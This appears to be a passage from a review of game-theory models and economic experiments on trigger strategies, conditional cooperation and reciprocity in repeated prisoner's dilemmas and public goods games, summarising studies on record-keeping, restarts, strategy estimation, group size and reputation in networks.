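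The next version adds what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, in which a player gives more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. With an endowment of 10, such a player might give 2 to a partner who gave nothing and 8 to a partner who gave everything, and two such players would converge on 5. Once these rules were possible, cooperation often arose but never lasted. Players who give more than their partners spread first. The extra amount they give then drifts, because everyone is already giving nearly everything. A little drift is enough for ambiguous players to invade, and players who always give less than their partners then replace them. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

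Ambiguous players never become established, so an observer would probably not see them and a modeller might leave them out. Efferson and colleagues point out that ambiguous rules arise from small mutations of the simpler ones, so excluding them has no biological justification. In their model, competition between groups often restored cooperation by keeping ambiguous players in check, even where it could not sustain cooperation by itself.

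### When partners change

Players who often change partners can retaliate against a particular defector only if they can learn how a new partner has behaved. In Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's (2019) *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, each player has a record that counts only past defections. Newborn players start at zero. Each defection adds one, and an act of cooperation occasionally adds one by mistake. When two players meet, they cooperate only if both records are below a limit K. This is a tolerant trigger strategy, but K applies to one person's past defections, whereas the trigger level k applies to the number of others cooperating now.

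If K is too low, mistakes eventually push nearly every long-lived player over the limit, and if it is too high, a player with a clean record can defect for a long time without punishment. Punishing someone with a bad record is also a defection, so it adds to the punisher's own record. A player one offence short of the limit must still prefer punishing such a partner to cooperating. Compared with defecting, cooperating must therefore reduce a player's payoff a lot when the partner defects but only a little when the partner cooperates.

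Clark and colleagues measure the two costs with

g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P),

and show that tolerant triggers can sustain cooperation only if g < l/(1 + l). With the usual payoffs g is 0.67 and l/(1 + l) is 0.25, so the condition fails. In fact no strategy based on such records can support cooperation in a stable way here, because g is greater than l. If the sucker's payoff were −2 instead of 0, l would be 3 and the condition would hold. At most three quarters of the population could then cooperate when lives are long and mistakes rare. The rule extends to groups if each member contributes only when all current partners have good records, again provided that defecting is much more tempting when others defect.

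Without records, a defector can start again with a new partner. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, model this as a game that returns to its first round whenever the two players' actions differ. Each player follows a fixed sequence of moves whose last move repeats forever. A plan to cooperate from the first round fails, because a defector can restart the game every time and earn 1.5 per round.

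Cooperation becomes stable only after a "hazing period" in which both players defect. If players are very patient, the number of opening defections must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the usual payoffs, one is enough. Two players who defect once and then cooperate soon average close to 1 per round, while a cheat alternates between earning 0.25 and 1.5, averaging 0.875. The same arithmetic applies to all-or-none, except that the round of mutual defection comes after the offence instead of at the start of the next relationship.

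Many sequences are stable, and evolution does not reliably lead to the best one. With the usual payoffs, 33 sequences of seven moves are stable, including constant defection. In simulations from random starting mixtures, populations tended towards sequences with longer hazing than necessary. But constant defection won from a smaller share of the starting mixtures as the sequences became longer and the players more patient.

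Accidental restarts weaken this second result, because some starting mixtures then still lead to constant defection. Cooperation remains possible if the chance of an accidental restart is below (R − P)/(T − P), which is 0.6 here. This limit is one minus grim trigger's threshold of 0.4, because a very long hazing period punishes a cheat almost as severely as permanent defection.

### Which results carry over

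In most of these models, conditional cooperators still need a starting share of the population to spread. All-or-none players spread among unconditional defectors only above a critical share, and generous players cannot invade defectors without help from other types. In the open-ended simulations, a little assortment can also make conditional cooperation common, as Boyd and colleagues found with relatedness among trigger players. Cycles between cooperation and defection recur too, but the long cooperative phases that Eriksson and Lindgren found in groups of six do not generalise, since pairs with unlimited strategies spent more time defecting than cooperating.

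The finding that larger groups sometimes cooperate more is the least secure, because it depends on the game never ending and players never making mistakes. Hilbe and colleagues found that larger groups cooperated less when players could use any memory-one strategy.

The conflict between tolerance and strictness appears in nearly every model, in σ for generous players and in K for players with records. Trigger levels describe that conflict well but include no way to resume cooperation after a mistake. Adding a way to resume is worthwhile even for purely selfish players, provided the others return to cooperation at the same time.

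## Whether people follow triggers in experiments

Experimenters can see how a trigger strategy responds to defection only after somebody defects. If two people cooperate in every round, each might be using grim trigger, tit for tat or unconditional cooperation, because all three produce the same choices. In a group of ten that cooperates throughout, each member's choices are consistent with every trigger level from s_0 to s_9. Experiments can therefore rule out some strategies, but they can identify the one a person is using only if people reach situations in which the strategies differ.

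### Playing in pairs

Most of the evidence comes from pairs who play a prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a random draw decides whether the game goes on, so the experimenter controls δ. People usually play many games, each with a new partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 15 studies with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices, including some single-round games for comparison.

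People respond more strongly to δ as they gain experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the pooled data to predict how often people cooperate in the opening round when T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least one third. In a person's first game, the predicted cooperation rate is 49 per cent if δ is 0.105 and 62 per cent if it is 0.895. By the fifteenth game, the rates are 20 per cent and 81 per cent. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cooperation also fell to low levels with experience wherever no equilibrium could support it. But in many games where δ is above the threshold, most people still defect.

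Experience with one partner also carries over to the next. People are about 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their previous partner did so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous game lasted fifteen rounds instead of five. Neither would matter to a player who used the same fixed rule with every partner. People seem to choose a rule according to what they expect of others. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* supports this with an experiment in which subjects reported what they thought their partner would do. Subjects who used different strategies had different expectations, and their strategies mostly made sense given those expectations.

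Doubts about the partner are only part of the explanation. *Facing the Grim Truth* removed them by having people play against a perfectly predictable computer. The best plan was to always cooperate if δ was above 0.5 and always defect if it was below. Both students and online workers departed markedly from this plan.

### Estimating the strategies

Researchers estimate strategies from choices by listing candidates and assuming that each person follows one of them in every game, apart from occasional mistakes. They then find the share of people following each strategy, and the rate of mistakes, that make the observed choices most likely.

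Suppose your partner cooperates, defects, and then cooperates twice, while you cooperate twice and then defect twice. Grim trigger predicts all four of your moves, tit for tat predicts the first three, and unconditional cooperation predicts only the first two. If people make mistakes in 5 per cent of their choices, the probability of your moves is 0.81 under grim trigger, 0.04 under tit for tat and 0.002 under unconditional cooperation. Had you both cooperated throughout, the probability would have been 0.81 under all three, and the researcher could not have told which you were using. Because the method assumes one strategy per person, the researcher can use a single game with a defection to infer which strategy that person used in games where both players always cooperated.

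The researcher can also ask people for their strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects both play and specify a plan for the whole game. The table gives the percentage who chose each strategy, with payoffs scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0:

| T and S | Lowest δ for grim trigger | δ in the experiment | Constant defection | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Other |
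|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.57 and −1.86 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 53 | 6 | 5 | 36 |
| 3.57 and −1.86 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 47 | 10 | 10 | 33 |
| 3.57 and −1.86 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 14 | 17 | 39 | 30 |
| 3.57 and −1.86 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 22 | 6 | 25 | 47 |
| 1.09 and −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 25 | 36 | 19 | 20 |
| 1.09 and −0.57 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 12 | 35 | 30 | 23 |

In the game with the large temptation, about half of the subjects always defect when δ is 0.5. Nearly half still do at 0.75, just above grim trigger's threshold, but only one in seven do at 0.9. The share doesn't fall further at 0.95, though only 36 people played that version. The most common "other" strategy in several of the games is suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection. At most 8 per cent of subjects choose unconditional cooperation in any of the six games.

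The total share of conditional cooperators is easier to establish than the split between grim trigger and tit for tat. For the game in the last row, an estimate from the choices in the earlier experiment put tit for tat at 55 per cent and grim trigger at 2, for a total of 57. The subjects who specified plans chose the two rules in nearly equal numbers, for a total of 65 per cent. The results could differ because different people took part or because the estimate allowed for only eleven candidate strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette warn that if a popular strategy is missing from the list, the method counts its users under the listed strategy most like it. When they estimated strategies from the choices of the people who had also specified plans, the estimates matched the plans fairly well.

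### What people do after a defection

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, question whether people use such definite rules at all. They reanalysed 12 of these experiments, with almost 145,000 decisions. The table compares how often experienced subjects cooperated after each kind of round with what the two rules prescribe:

| Previous round | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Observed |
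|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Only the player defected | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Both defected | 0% | 0% | 4% |

A mixture of people using the two rules could produce the 38 per cent in the third row, but not the 33 per cent in the second, where people using either rule would defect. Unconditional cooperators would cooperate there, but they are rare. Some people may use lenient rules, which forgive a first defection. The economists Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had found people using such rules in games where players could not observe each other's moves accurately.

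Backhaus and Breitmoser conclude that most cooperators randomise. They fitted 1,046 combinations of deterministic rules, allowing for mistakes, and compared them with a model of three types. One type almost always defects. The other two cooperate with a probability of about 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after a round in which one player defected and 0.1 after mutual defection. They differ only in how likely they are to cooperate in the first round. Even with those probabilities fixed in advance, this model did at least as well as the best combination of deterministic rules, and significantly better for inexperienced subjects. As δ rises, there are fewer defectors and more of the type that cooperates more readily at the start, but each type's reaction to a defection hardly changes.

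Their comparison of models is more convincing than their test of individual subjects because it allows for occasional mistakes. Among subjects who had faced a partner's one-sided defection at least five times, only 141 of 448 responded in a way that differed significantly from tossing a coin. But with five observations, a single mistake is enough to make a strict punisher's choices statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses.

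In practice, this behaviour is fairly close to grim trigger, although people hesitate before giving up on a partner. At the observed rates, after one player defects alone, the pair returns to mutual cooperation in the next round about one time in eight and moves to mutual defection about four times in ten. After both defect, they both cooperate in the next round less than one time in 600.

People also punish more strictly when they have to write the rule down. Backhaus and Breitmoser cite an experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which subjects either chose round by round or committed to a rule for twenty games. After a round in which only their partner had defected, subjects cooperated 35 per cent of the time when choosing round by round and 17 per cent when bound by their rule. Backhaus and Breitmoser think commitment changes the incentives, since a rule that applies to twenty games spreads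 the risk of meeting a bad partner. If so, plans like those in the first table may overstate how closely people follow triggers.

### Groups of up to nine

In a group, a player could set the trigger at any of several levels, and the evidence is less direct. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 subjects in Düsseldorf play 21 games each, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Games lasted 60 seconds on average and ended at random, and players could change their choice at any moment. Mutual cooperation paid 14 and mutual defection 10. In the basic version, a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6.

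As in Eriksson and Lindgren's model, payoffs depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so these four numbers were the same in every group. The lowest δ at which grim trigger deters defection was therefore one half in every group, and the actual δ was far higher. The screen showed the share of the group that was cooperating, which is all a player needs to know to follow a trigger level.

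About half of the subjects could only cooperate or defect. Their cooperation rate fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. In groups of four or more, cooperation almost disappeared within the first minute. Pairs and groups of three cooperated much more in their last seven games than in their first seven, but larger groups did not.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann explain the decline by players' uncertainty about one another. Suppose that each of the others uses grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. In the basic version, a player in a group of n does better with grim trigger than with constant defection if

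pⁿ⁻¹ × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.

The experiment's δ was 0.9983 for each tenth of a second, which makes δ/(1 − δ) equal to 599. For cooperation to be worthwhile, a player in a pair has to believe that p, the chance that any one other player is a cooperator, is at least 0.2 per cent. The minimum rises to 12 per cent in a group of four and 45 per cent in a group of nine, because all the other players have to be cooperators.

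This calculation assumes that everyone who cooperates uses the strictest trigger. Tolerant players would need less confidence. In the basic version, a cooperator does better than under universal defection as soon as more than half of the others cooperate, so a coalition of six in a group of nine would be worth maintaining. If people had suitable trigger levels, some large groups should have settled into such coalitions, but groups of four or more moved towards universal defection. Strict triggers would produce this pattern, but so would gradual matching by people who give slightly less than the others do, or learning that cooperation is not worthwhile, and the group averages cannot show which explanation is right.

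Martínez-Martínez and Normann gave the other subjects a slider that let them choose any degree of cooperation. Players could have started with a small, safe contribution and raised it as their partners followed. In Takezawa and Price's evolutionary models, graded responses had helped reciprocity. In the laboratory, however, subjects cooperated much less with the slider than without it, and only a few pairs came close to full cooperation. Too few players were willing to raise their contribution first.

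### Sharp thresholds or gradual matching

Economists can also ask people in advance how much they would give for each amount the others might give. Trigger players would choose to give nothing if the others gave up to a certain amount, and everything if the others gave more.

In the best-known study of this kind, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Students listed how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others. One randomly chosen member of each group had to follow their list, so the answers had consequences. Half of the students gave more when the others gave more. About three in ten gave nothing whatever the others did, which makes them unconditional defectors. Another 14 per cent raised their contributions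 until the others gave about half of their tokens on average, then lowered them as the others gave more.

The average schedule rises gradually and stays a little below exact matching. Individual schedules could still be steps, because the average would also rise gradually if ten people each switched from giving nothing to giving everything at a different point. The category of people who "give more when others give more" includes both those who switch all at once and those who increase their giving gradually. The game also lasted only one round, so the willingness to reciprocate in these schedules does not depend on any threat about the future.

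People also react gradually in repeated games, as long as returns are proportional to contributions. For *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) ran 16 versions of a public goods game with more than 1,600 students in Beijing. In the ten two-player versions, the partners received 48 units a round between them, split either equally or 36 to 12. In some versions, one partner's contributions were also more productive than the other's.

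In the linear games, a unit contributed by a player of average productivity returned 0.8 units to each player in the pair, so players were tempted to keep it. Pairs with equal endowments contributed about 70 per cent of what they had. In every version, players gave more if their partner had given more in the previous round. A model in which people cared about fairness but did not reciprocate could not explain such large contributions.

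In the threshold games, each partner received 20 units if total contributions reached a set level, and nothing extra otherwise. With equal endowments of 24, the pair needed to contribute 24 in total. If your partner gives 12, you end up with 32 by giving 12 and with 24 by giving nothing, so cooperating is the better choice even in a single round. If your partner gives 20, you need to give only 4, so a generous partner is a reason to give less. Players' contributions were either weakly or negatively related to what their partner had given before, and most often each gave half. A trigger player's threat has little use in this game, because anyone who lets the total fall short already loses the 20 units.

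When partners have unequal endowments, a player who wants to reciprocate has to decide whether the richer one should give the same amount or the same share, a question that does not arise in models with identical players. In the linear games with unequal endowments, the richer partner gave more units but a smaller share. Pairs came closest to full cooperation when the richer partner was also the more productive one, and both then gave everything in 43.5 per cent of rounds. In the threshold games, pairs with unequal endowments missed the target more often, especially in the early rounds.

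### When everyone can see a defection

A trigger strategy should deter defection more strongly if a defector also loses the cooperation of people who only heard about the offence. The sociologists Werner Raub and Jeroen Weesie modelled this idea with people playing separate two-person dilemmas within a network. In one version, players know only how others have treated them and stop cooperating with anyone who has defected against them. In the other, they see every game in the network and stop cooperating with anyone who has defected against anybody.

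Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, tested the model with 156 students in 26 groups of six. Each group played for 40 periods. In every period, each student played with two of the other five, and the payoffs were T = 60, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 0. If everybody sees everything, the trigger strategy is an equilibrium under the usual grim trigger condition, here δ above one half. If players see only their own games, a defector can go on to exploit partners who have not yet been cheated, and the condition becomes

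δ > (T − R)/[T − P − (R − P)(1 − π)],

where π is the chance that two given members meet in a period. With π = 0.4, the threshold is 20/28, or 5/7. Corten and colleagues therefore expected more cooperation in the groups that could see everything.

Corten and colleagues did not find that full information increased cooperation. Groups with full information cooperated slightly less than the others among the first 14 groups and slightly more among the other 12. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there was almost no difference in the pooled data. In the first game between each pair of students, where fear of a bad reputation should already have an effect, cooperation was slightly lower with full information in both sets of groups. An earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues had found cooperation about 19 percentage points higher with full information, though without significance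 tests. Corten and colleagues calculate that they would very probably have detected a gap that large.

The result counts against reputation as a general remedy, but it does not refute the trigger equilibrium. A 40-period game is as long as an open-ended game with δ = 0.975 is on average, and this δ is far above both thresholds. Apart from the problem of the known last period, cooperation was therefore about equally available to both kinds of group. Constant defection was also an equilibrium for both. A stricter test would use a δ between 1/2 and 5/7, where the trigger strategy is an equilibrium only with full information.

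Mistakes are another possible reason. If Ann defects against Bob by accident and everyone follows the trigger rule, then without shared information only the two of them stop cooperating with each other. With shared information, the next people to meet Ann defect against her, and the others then see those people defect and stop cooperating with them too, until the whole group defects. Corten and colleagues reasoned that full information should therefore make groups differ more from one another, since some would escape such accidents and others would not. In the final periods, cooperation varied more between the fully informed groups in the second set, but not significantly more in the first. Their subjects could also see whether somebody had defected first or was retaliating, and they may have forgiven retaliation, which the trigger rule does not allow.
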